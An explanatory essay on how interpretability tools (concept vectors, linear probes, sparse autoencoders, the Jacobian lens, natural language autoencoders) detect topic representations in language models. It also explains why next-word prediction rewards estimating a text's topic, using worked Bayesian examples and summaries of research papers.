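# Why language models represent the topic of a text without being asked about it

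## What it means for a concept to be present in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many activations contain information about the text's topic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes strongly active almost only where the text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. This happens whether or not anyone has asked the model about bridges. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has several methods for detecting such information. They measure different things, so the claim that a model represents a subject "strongly" means little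 unless we know which method and measure it is based on.

A small experiment from 2025 shows the difficulty. A user of Ember, Goodfire's platform for looking inside the open model Llama-70B, asked the model to say in about ten words what the Eiffel Tower is while thinking to itself about flowers, without mentioning them. For each piece of the answer, Ember listed the most active features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Only about six fitted on the screen, and none of those shown for any part of the answer related to flowers. The list did include a few features that did not appear when the user asked only about the tower: one for absence or exclusion, and several for offensive or inappropriate requests.

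In the discussion that followed, the experimenter guessed that the model might represent flowers strongly even if the user had only mentioned them, because the word was in the prompt. The experimenter would have bet that flower features were more active than they would have been after a request to think about cheese. This is topical activation, in which a concept becomes active because the surrounding text makes it relevant. The experimenter was much less sure that the request to *think* about flowers added anything, since it was hard to see what in training would have rewarded a model for obeying it. Such an effect would be instructed attention, in which a concept becomes active because the prompt tells the model to think about it. Both are guesses that the Ember test doesn't settle, although later experiments have given similar instructions to stronger models and examined them with better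 tools.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "crookedly" as several tokens, including "ook" and "edly". At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. This vector starts out holding little more than the identity of the token, then passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a second component, the MLP, transforms the information at the current position. The explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) stresses that each component adds its result to the vector without erasing the old contents, so the stream works as a shared memory that every later layer can read.

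After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Most of the model's training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in existing text. This training objective, called next-word prediction, does not include topics.

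An activation is the residual-stream vector at one position and one layer, and no single number in it stands for flowers. Interpretability work mostly relies on two hypotheses, which Templeton and colleagues set out. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the further the vector extends in that direction, the more of the concept there is. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model holds many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. A measurement along the flower direction therefore also picks up a little of every other direction that is not quite perpendicular to it, so we should expect some readings above zero even in a text about tax law.

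### Five instruments

The concept vector is the easiest of the instruments to build. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average of the same recording over 100 other concepts:

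$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} h_j$$

The subtraction removes whatever all such prompts have in common, such as the fact that a user wants information. To look for the concept in some other text, one takes an activation $h$ from that text and computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

$$\cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

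Researchers can also use such vectors to change a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected representations of known concepts into a model's activations and measured how this affected what the model reported about its own state.

A concept vector is the difference between a model's activations on different sets of prompts, so it also captures anything else that differs between those sets. A vector for flowers may include some gardening, some romance, and some of the tone people use when writing about them. The activations are also recorded when the model is about to write about flowers at length, and it is not obvious that the model represents flowers the same way when it only reads about them. For another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over prompts that implied the same unstated concept through different cues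 and asked different questions about it, which makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one prompt.

A linear probe is a classifier fitted to a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from, say, Spanish and non-Spanish passages, labels them, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the activation $h$ comes from a Spanish passage and negative otherwise. Fitting finds the direction that best separates the labels, which need not be the direction in which the two groups' averages differ. Probes take little compute to fit, but each covers only the property the researcher chose to label. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model itself may not use it, as both *J-Space* and Gurnee and colleagues point out.

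The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which lay behind the Ember test, does without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using as few of them as possible on any one token. In the version of Templeton and colleagues, the strength of feature $i$ on an activation $x$ is

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

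where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, with $d_i$ the dictionary direction for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty is what forces most features to stay silent. Afterwards somebody, a person or another model, has to look at the texts that excite a feature most and decide what to call it.

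Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature in the smallest dictionary responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower. One would expect a topical feature like this in an answer about the tower. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. If the dictionary for Llama-70B behaved similarly, a screen with six features showed a few per cent of the active ones.

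There are further reasons to be careful when a search for a feature finds nothing. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the dictionary may miss as much as a third of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. More seriously, Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when the text matches its label. They could show that the bridge is in the text when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, but they could not rigorously show that the feature is active whenever the bridge is in the text. An argument from a missing flower feature depends on the second claim.

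### The Jacobian lens

With the fourth instrument researchers start from the model's output. The older logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and feeds it straight into the unembedding, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This works tolerably in late layers. In early ones it tends to yield gibberish, because the layers in between also change the coordinates in which the model stores things. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues puts in an estimate of what those layers do. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change: here, how much each number in the final residual stream at position $t'$ shifts when one nudges each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The lens uses the average of that table,

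$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over a thousand ordinary text sequences. Reading an activation then takes one extra multiplication before the usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

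where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's own rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or at some later point.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use the model is making of that direction in that prompt. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a nudge towards *spider* would mostly push up the token "8", and a lens built from this prompt alone would tie the spider direction to the number. A thousand unrelated texts hardly ever ask for a number of legs, so averaging over them leaves the one effect the direction has nearly everywhere, which is to make the word "spider" more likely if an occasion for it arises. *J-Space* gives a similar case on Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt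 "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first across layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

The J-lens's construction also determines what it misses. It has one direction per token, so a concept without a one-token name has no entry of its own. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader must combine. The list of tokens also doesn't show how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model has nothing there that could be put into words or the lens fails to detect it. They found a similar ambiguity with number words, which had weak readings and responded poorly to interventions. The model may handle small numbers in some other format, or its directions for them may not line up with the tokens.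 Most importantly, the lens is designed to detect only what the model represents in a form that is ready to be put into words, so a topic could influence every sentence a model writes and still be missing from the list.

### The natural language autoencoder

The fifth instrument produces prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

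$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR stands for the reconstructor, so a description earns its keep by containing whatever the reconstructor needs. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance. Since neither part is restricted to directions, the method may in principle pick up information that a linear probe or an SAE cannot.

The verbalizer also produces false claims. Its description of a text on Korean historical records said that the text cited a particular chronicle, which it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme held up more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims which recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, before its main training, the verbalizer was trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been instructed to list the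 features most useful for predicting the next words, with genre and register as suggestions. The verbalizer therefore starts with a tendency to describe text in those terms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases and that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. Its descriptions of topic are best treated as hypotheses to check with another method.

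### What "strongly represented" can mean

When researchers say a concept is strongly represented, they may mean any of four quantities. Each also depends on something other than the concept, so each needs its own baseline.

| Measure | What it is | What else moves it | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | How far the activation extends along the concept's direction | The overall length of the activation, which varies by layer and token | The same projection, at the same layer, on text without the concept |
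| Cosine similarity | The projection divided by the activation's length | Everything else in the activation, including parts common to all text | Cosines for unrelated concepts on the same activation |
| Rank | The concept's place in a list sorted by score | The size of the dictionary and the competition from other concepts | The concept's rank when the prompt leaves it out, and the ranks of control concepts |
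| Share of variance | The fraction of the variation in activations that the chosen directions account for | How many directions the researcher allows | An equal number of random directions |

A made-up example shows how much the four measures can disagree. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 64, and its projection on the flower direction is 6.4. The cosine is then 0.1, and the flower direction accounts for the square of that, or 1%, of the activation's squared length. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so 0.1 is about six times what chance would give. Flowers might still rank fortieth in the list, if thirty-nine other features scored higher. The same activation could therefore be described as having a negligible flower component, one far above chance, or one too far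 down the list to appear on the first screen. Real activations don't behave like random vectors, so comparing a concept with other concepts is safer than comparing it with chance.

A concept is strongly represented, at a given layer and position and on a given measure, when its reading there exceeds both its reading in a matched text that lacks the concept and the readings for unrelated concepts in the same text, by a margin that is large relative to the usual variation in those readings. The Ember test measured only rank, with a cut-off at six, and only on the tokens of the answer. It could have shown that flowers ranked near the top, but not that they were weakly represented. The experimenter's proposed comparison with cheese would improve on this by varying the concept. But both prompts would still ask the model to think about something, so even a clearly higher reading for flowers could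 be due entirely to the word's presence in the prompt.

The shares of variance that these methods explain are not directly comparable. An SAE explains at least 65%, a natural language autoencoder 60 to 80%, and the J-lens directions never more than 10%. But the SAE uses up to about 300 directions from a dictionary of millions, and the natural language autoencoder uses a description of several hundred tokens. The J-lens figure is based on about 25 directions, each tied to a vocabulary token, and counts only what they explain beyond an equal number of random directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can account for its J-space component, and they split concept vectors in the same way. With up to 16 J-lens directions for each concept, the J-space component held a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. About 93% of what distinguishes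 the model's state before it talks about a concept therefore lies outside the directions that correspond to words it might say.

The sayable part is not weak, even though its share of the variance is only 6 to 7%. That share corresponds to a cosine of about a quarter between the concept vector and its J-space component, far more than chance would give for any single direction. *J-Space* warns against reading a share of variance as a share of the model's dimensions or information. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another along the small component, the model's reports followed the swap much more often than when they did the same along the large remainder.

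## Why predicting the next word rewards an estimate of the topic

The person who ran the Ember test guessed that the word "flowers" in a prompt would make flower features more active, whatever the prompt went on to ask for. The way language models learn gives a reason to expect this. Although the training objective does not include topics, a model that forms an estimate of the topic can predict better than one that does not, and training strengthens whatever improves the predictions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

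1. Training adjusts the model's weights so as to lower its loss on the next word.
2. The topic of a text changes which words are likely to come next.
3. The text does not come with its topic attached, so the model has to infer the topic from the words so far.
4. Therefore a model whose activations contain a good estimate of the topic reaches a lower loss than an otherwise equal model without one.

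The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% lowers the loss from 4.61 to 3.91 nats. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding text, so training favours accurate probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, not just the most likely one.

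A text's topic changes the probability of the word "mortgage" but not of the word "the". A model usually has to infer the topic, because a text on mortgages seldom names its subject at the start, and a text in Spanish doesn't state that it is in Spanish. Topic variables are unstated properties of a text, such as its subject, language or genre, that change which words are likely.

A model might get the same benefit without representing a topic, for instance by storing which words tend to follow which. To see whether that would be enough, we need to write down what the topic contributes to a prediction.

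### The next word as a mixture over topics

Let $x_{1:n}$ stand for the first $n$ words of a text and $t$ for its topic. The rules of probability allow us to split the prediction by topic:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_t p(x_{n+1}\mid t,\, x_{1:n})\;p(t\mid x_{1:n})$$

The last factor is the posterior probability of the topic, which is its probability in the light of the words so far. This equation holds for any text and for any way of sorting texts into topics, including silly ones, so it cannot show that a model needs topics. It becomes informative if the words are independent of each other given the topic, because the earlier words then drop out of the other factor:

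$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_t p(x_{n+1}\mid t)\;p(t\mid x_{1:n})$$

Now the earlier words affect the prediction only through the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior itself. One multiplies the topic's initial probability by the probability of each word under that topic, then rescales so that the topics add up to one:

$$p(t\mid x_{1:n}) \;\propto\; p(t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid t)$$

Suppose there are only two topics, gardening and finance, which are equally likely at the outset and have these invented word probabilities:

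| Word | In gardening texts | In finance texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| soil | 1% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 |
| plant | 2% | 0.5% | 4 to 1 |
| bulb | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50 to 1 |
| the | 5% | 5% | 1 to 1 |

Leaving grammar aside, let a text begin with "soil" and "plant". The odds on gardening start at 1 to 1, rise to 10 to 1 after "soil", and reach 40 to 1 after "plant", which is a weaker clue because finance texts mention factories. The posterior for gardening is therefore 40/41, or about 97.6%. The probability of "bulb" before and after these two words is

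$$p(\text{bulb}) = \tfrac12(0.5\%) + \tfrac12(0.01\%) = 0.255\%$$

$$p(\text{bulb}\mid \text{soil, plant}) = \tfrac{40}{41}(0.5\%) + \tfrac{1}{41}(0.01\%) \approx 0.488\%$$

If "bulb" does come next, a model with this estimate has a loss about 0.65 nats lower, or $\ln(0.488/0.255)$, than a model that still treats the topics as equally likely. If the model were given gardening as the topic, the reduction would be 0.67 nats, so two words were enough for nearly all of the possible reduction. "Soil" alone would have given 0.58 nats.

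The same calculation gives "the" a probability of 5% both before and after, whatever the posterior is. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the estimate doesn't improve the model's prediction of this word.

An estimate of the topic can also make a prediction worse. Suppose that "dividend" has a probability of 0.01% in gardening texts and 0.5% in finance texts. After "soil" and "plant" its probability falls from 0.255% to about 0.022%, so if the text turns out to be about a cement company and "dividend" does come next, the model's loss is 2.45 nats higher than it would have been without the estimate. But given those two words, "dividend" should come next only about once in 4,600 cases, and "bulb" about once in 205. Averaged over all the words that could follow, in proportion to how often they really do, the gain is

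$$\sum_{x} p(x\mid x_{1:n})\,\ln\frac{p(x\mid x_{1:n})}{p(x)}$$

which is never negative, and is zero only if the earlier words leave every probability where it was. In the example, treating all words other than "soil", "plant", "bulb" and "dividend" as a single word, it comes to about 0.006 nats per word. That is tiny next to 0.65, since most words are more like "the" than like "bulb". Real topics differ in far more than four words, though, and training adds up such gains over an enormous amount of text.

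### What a summary of the past has to contain

Statisticians call a summary of the past a predictive sufficient statistic if, given the summary, knowing the past in full would not improve the prediction of what comes next. In the two-topic example, the full list of earlier words is such a statistic, and so is a count of how often each word occurred. The smallest one is a single number, the posterior probability that the topic is gardening. All texts that give odds of 40 to 1 lead to the same predictions, whichever words they contain.

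A transformer needs a summary of this kind because its prediction depends only on the residual-stream vector at the last position after the last layer. This vector must therefore contain all the information about the preceding text that the prediction uses. If the prediction is as good as it can be, the vector is a predictive sufficient statistic. In the example, we can calculate the topic estimate from the prediction. If $w$ is the posterior for gardening, the probability of "bulb" is $0.01\% + 0.49\%\times w$, so a model that correctly gives it 0.488% has implicitly set $w$ to 0.976. A model that had instead learned how often "bulb" follows each combination of earlier words would give the same 0.488%, from which we could calculate the same $w$. With more than two topics, we need the probabilities of several words, and the topics' word distributions must differ enough to be told apart. We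 could not distinguish two topics with identical word probabilities, but doing so would not improve the model's predictions.

The example took for granted that texts have topics. For one kind of sequence, a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti makes this assumption unnecessary. A sequence is exchangeable if putting its words in a different order leaves its probability unchanged. The words may still depend on one another: "soil" can make "bulb" more likely, provided that it doesn't matter which of them comes first. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that every exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden parameter $\theta$ had been drawn at random and each word had then come independently from a distribution that $\theta$ determines:

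$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta$$

Dividing this formula for $n+1$ words by the probability of the first $n$, and applying Bayes' rule, gives

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta$$

This is the mixture over topics again, with an integral in place of the sum because $\theta$ can vary continuously. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) used it to explain why language models might learn topics. Next-word prediction trains a model to match the left side, and the right side contains a posterior over $\theta$, a hidden variable that is not given to the model. On exchangeable text, a perfect predictor therefore gives the same answers as a system that infers $\theta$ from the words and predicts from that.

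The equivalence is between probabilities, so it does not guarantee that a simple method can read the posterior from the activations, or that the hidden variable is something a person would recognise as a topic. Experiments are needed to test both.

### Recovering topic mixtures from trained models

To have a definite target, Zhang and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard statistical model of topics. In LDA, a topic is a list of word probabilities, and a document is a mixture of topics, say 70% gardening and 30% finance. To produce each word, one picks a topic at random in those proportions, then a word according to that topic's probabilities. The mixture is the hidden parameter $\theta$. Word order doesn't affect a document's probability, so LDA documents meet the conditions of de Finetti's theorem exactly.

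In the synthetic experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 such documents of 100 words each, with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch to predict the next word in these documents. They froze the transformer and fitted a linear probe on 1,000 new documents to predict each document's true topic mixture from the final-layer vector at the last word. On 1,000 further documents, the probe correctly identified the largest topic 82.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. In two harder versions, with topics more evenly mixed within each document, the score fell to 75.5% and 70.5%. LDA, which suits these data perfectly, scored 87%, 82.6% and 79.6% on the three versions.

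A small BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words anywhere in a passage, did as well as the next-word transformer in the easiest version, scoring 83.6%. In the two harder versions it dropped to 51.5% and 46.6%. Zhang and colleagues had expected some difference, because BERT predicts each masked word separately, using the same unmasked words, which makes its training a less expressive form of inference about the topics.

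Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain table of word vectors together with a probe to predict only the topic mixture. Although the table never learned to predict words, it scored 85.8%, 80.9% and 79.4%, better than the transformer in every version. Single words evidently reveal a good deal about the topic. Perhaps the transformer merely gave each word its own vector, and the probe learned which vectors went with which topics.

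Zhang and colleagues tested this by making five datasets from five different sets of topics, training a separate transformer on each, and probing every transformer on all five. The probes worked well only when the transformer had been trained on documents with the same topics. If a probe needed only distinct word vectors, it should have worked nearly as well on the other datasets, so the transformer had organised its vectors around the topics it had learned to predict. The contrast was weaker for BERT. A model that had learned only which topics each word tends to go with could perhaps pass this test too. But the transformer's probe used only the vector at the last word, and one word gives little information about the proportions of five topics in a hundred-word document, so the transformer must have combined evidence from the earlier words in that vector.

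For real text, Zhang and colleagues probed existing models: three sizes of GPT-2, two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and two sizes of BERT. They used internet discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups and Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. Nobody knows the true mixture of topics in a real document, so they fitted LDA to each collection and used its mixtures as the target. As a baseline, they probed a "null" GPT-2 with untrained, random weights. The table gives the share of documents for which the probe and LDA agreed on the largest topic.

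| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT (110M) | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2, untrained | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

Random guessing would give 5% with 20 topics and 1% with 100, so even the untrained network does much better than chance. The untrained network gives each word an arbitrary vector. Zhang and colleagues got their best results on real text by averaging the vectors over a whole document, which for this network produces a scrambled word count, and a probe can learn to read topics from that. The evidence that training produces a representation of the topic is therefore the gap between the trained and untrained models'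 scores, about 34 percentage points for the smallest GPT-2 on newsgroups with 20 topics and 29 on Wikipedia. Because of the averaging, these scores also don't show that a single activation contains the document's topic, which the synthetic experiment did show.

The differences between the trained models deserve less weight. Llama 2 has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but scores only slightly higher on newsgroups. The Wikipedia scores come from only 60 test documents, so a single document changes the score by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that earlier layers worked about as well as later ones.

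LDA's topics are unlikely to be the ones a language model itself distinguishes, so a probe based on them could miss a fine distinction in the activations that no LDA topic captures. *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models* (2025) instead starts from a model's own next-word predictions and looks for the latent topics that would reconstruct them. These topics scored higher on coherence and diversity than those of leading topic models, and they followed changes of theme within a text.

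### A probe may find what the model does not use

As usual with probes, all these scores could come from the probe itself inferring the topic from the document's words, which the activations contain in some form. If so, a probe could recover the topic even if predicting the next word did not reward the model for estimating it.

If an estimate of the topic helps GPT-2 to predict, GPT-2 should predict better at positions where a probe can read the right topic from its vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested this at 100 positions spread evenly through each newsgroup post, over 700,000 tokens in all. They compared the probe's success at each position with GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicted. After allowing for the position of the token and for differences in difficulty between documents, they found that the perplexity measure was 0.15 lower where the probe got the topic right,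 against a baseline of 4.65 and a typical variation between tokens of 3.22.

With so many tokens, the association is almost certainly real. It is also small, as we would expect if most words, like "the", depend little on the topic. But something else could explain the correlation. For example, a passage full of stock phrases might be both easy to predict and easy to classify. To show that the model uses its estimate of the topic, a researcher has to change the estimate inside the model and see whether the predictions change.

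The argument from sufficient statistics is stronger than the evidence from probes, but only if its assumptions hold. If the topic posterior is all that the preceding text contributes to an optimal prediction, a model that predicts optimally must use something equivalent to that posterior. Real text doesn't meet this condition, because the preceding text always contributes other information too.

### Real text has word order

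"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Text is therefore not exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem does not apply to it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the theorem may still hold approximately at the level of topics, because word order has little effect on a document's topic.

This is plausible, but one can be more specific about what goes wrong. The general equation for splitting a prediction by topic survives, since it never assumed independence:

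$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_t p(x_{n+1}\mid t,\, x_{1:n})\;p(t\mid x_{1:n})$$

Because the earlier words now stay in the first factor, the topic matters less wherever nearby words already settle the prediction. Knowing whether the text is about travel or politics makes little difference after "The capital of France is", but it makes more after "She went out and bought a". Training rewards an estimate of the topic only as far as it improves the prediction beyond everything else the model has worked out from the context, and in some places it adds nothing.

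The other consequence is that words are no longer independent evidence of the topic. In the two-topic example, multiplying the ratios for three occurrences of "soil" would give odds of 1,000 to 1 on gardening. In a real text, a writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again whatever the subject, so the second and third occurrences should count for less. A model that multiplied the ratios would assign far too much probability to one topic, which would increase its loss. Training should therefore favour an estimate of the topic that accounts for repetition, which is harder to compute than a product.

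The link between prediction and hidden variables doesn't depend on exchangeability, however. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work to models in which a hidden state changes over the sequence, so that order matters. The predictive sufficient statistic is then a distribution over the current state, and their probes recovered it from transformers more easily than related quantities that prediction doesn't require. That difference bears on the worry about probes, because it would be less expected if the probes were computing the distribution themselves instead of reading it from the transformers.

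*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* tests the same idea on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. From the process alone, the paper derives the pattern that an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state should form, in this case a particular fractal. The residual-stream activations of a trained transformer had this geometry. Such a detailed match is hard to explain as leftover information about single tokens. The researchers in both studies knew the process that had generated their sequences, but nobody has a complete model of the hidden states behind English prose.

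### Why the estimate might lie along a direction

Most tools for finding concepts look for directions in activation space, but the argument so far implies only that the information is there in some form. Several theoretical papers try to show that next-word prediction also favours representing it linearly, as a direction.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generates both the context and the next token. Topics such as sports, politics and technology are among their examples. Write $f(x)$ for the model's final vector after context $x$, and $g(y)$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $y$. The model's score for $y$, before the softmax, is the product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. If the model has learned the true probabilities, comparing any token with a fixed reference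 token $y_0$ gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \ln p(y\mid x) - \ln p(y_0\mid x)$$

If enough tokens have differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ that point in independent directions, we can solve these equations for the final vector $f(x)$, which is then an exact linear function of the logarithms of next-word probabilities. Liu and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition. It is mild, since randomly initialised weights almost never violate it.

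Their main result replaces the next words with the concepts:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\ln p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i + b$$

Here $c_i$ runs over every combination of values that the concepts can take, $A$ is a fixed matrix, and $b$ is a fixed vector. If two contexts differ in a single two-valued concept, their vectors differ along one fixed direction. That would explain why subtracting averages yields a concept vector, why adding such a vector changes what a model writes, and why linear probes work.

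The approximation needs stronger conditions than diversity. The context and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts. Swapping one reference token for another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts, both when the tokens are considered alone and when they follow the context. Liu and colleagues argue that these conditions are natural because any one token involves only a few concepts. I expect the conditions to be a problem for topics, because words that reveal a topic change its probability a lot. In the example, "soil" alone raises the probability of gardening to 91%, while "the" leaves it at 50%.

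The same example shows what happens when the conditions fail. As evidence for gardening accumulates, the odds can grow from 40 to 1 to 4,000 to 1, and their logarithm can keep growing without limit. But the probability of "bulb" rises only from 0.488% to a ceiling just under 0.5%. An ideal predictor's final vector must therefore level off, because being surer of a topic that is already clear barely improves the prediction. If the vector were a linear function of the log posterior, the score for "bulb" relative to "the" would keep rising too.

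Liu and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated data with random networks of hidden concepts. As the number of observed variables grew, the observations came closer to determining the concepts, and a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately. For real models, they used 27 contrasts, each made of pairs that differ in one two-valued concept, as "man" and "woman" differ in gender. For each contrast they computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier, then compared every vector with every classifier. In the Llama 2 and Pythia families, each classifier aligned much more closely with the difference vector for its own contrast than with the others.

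Part of that agreement was expected, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the difference vectors. The low agreement between different contrasts is more informative, because it indicates that the models represent these concepts separately. These results don't directly test whether models represent the topic of a whole document. Liu and colleagues also looked for the single SAE feature that best tracked each concept's estimated probability, and the average correlation stayed below 0.8 in all four types of SAE they trained. So even where a linear representation exists, a single SAE feature may measure it imperfectly.

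Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linearity in another way. In their model, a context determines some two-valued concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open, and the next token, "king" or "queen", determines gender. Suppose the odds of male versus female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, regardless of the other concepts. Then the difference between the unembedding vectors of "king" and "queen" has the same dot product with the vector of every such context as the difference between those of "man" and "woman". The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the space spanned by those context vectors, so they are parallel within that space.

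Equal odds everywhere is a strong assumption, and simulations by Jiang and colleagues produced linear representations without it. They attribute this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. When a context rules a concept out, training has to push the corresponding probabilities towards zero, which amounts to separating two classes with an ever wider margin. Earlier mathematical work had shown that gradient descent on such a problem converges on the direction with the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified loss and with the context vectors held fixed, the differences for a given concept all converge on the same direction.

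Jiang and colleagues' account fits gender better than it fits topics. It assumes that the next token is enough to determine the value of every concept. This is roughly right for gender when the token is "queen", but the word "the" doesn't show whether a text is about gardening. Their evidence for topics is therefore indirect: gradient descent tends to favour linear solutions in a related, simpler problem.

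Suppose a model just learns which words follow which. Its statistics form a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every next word. In the two-topic example, every row is a weighted average of the same two rows, one for gardening and one for finance, so the model can reproduce the whole table from those two rows and two weights per context. The weights represent the topic, so storing the statistics efficiently means representing the topic. Yize Zhao's thesis *The implicit geometry of language* (2025) analyses tables of this kind for an idealised model and shows that their main axes of variation line up with interpretable directions among the model's vectors. Training picks up the dominant axes first, so the model learns coarse distinctions before fine ones. Zhao found the same alignment in trained transformers. A broad subject that affects thousands of words should therefore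 be among the easier things for a model to learn, and a narrow one that affects a handful should come later or not at all.

### Good prediction does not fix one internal format

Even a perfect predictor has a great deal of freedom in how it represents what it knows. Take any invertible matrix $M$, multiply every final vector by $M$, and multiply every unembedding vector by the inverse of its transpose. All the scores stay the same:

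$$(Mf)\cdot(M^{-\top}g) = f\cdot g$$

If we ignore the model's rescaling step, the two versions make identical predictions and so have the same loss. But if $M$ stretched the gardening direction tenfold and the unembedding shrank to match, the raw projection on that direction would be ten times larger. Cosines and shares of variance would change too. For example, two concepts with perpendicular directions in one version could have directions 45 degrees apart in the other.

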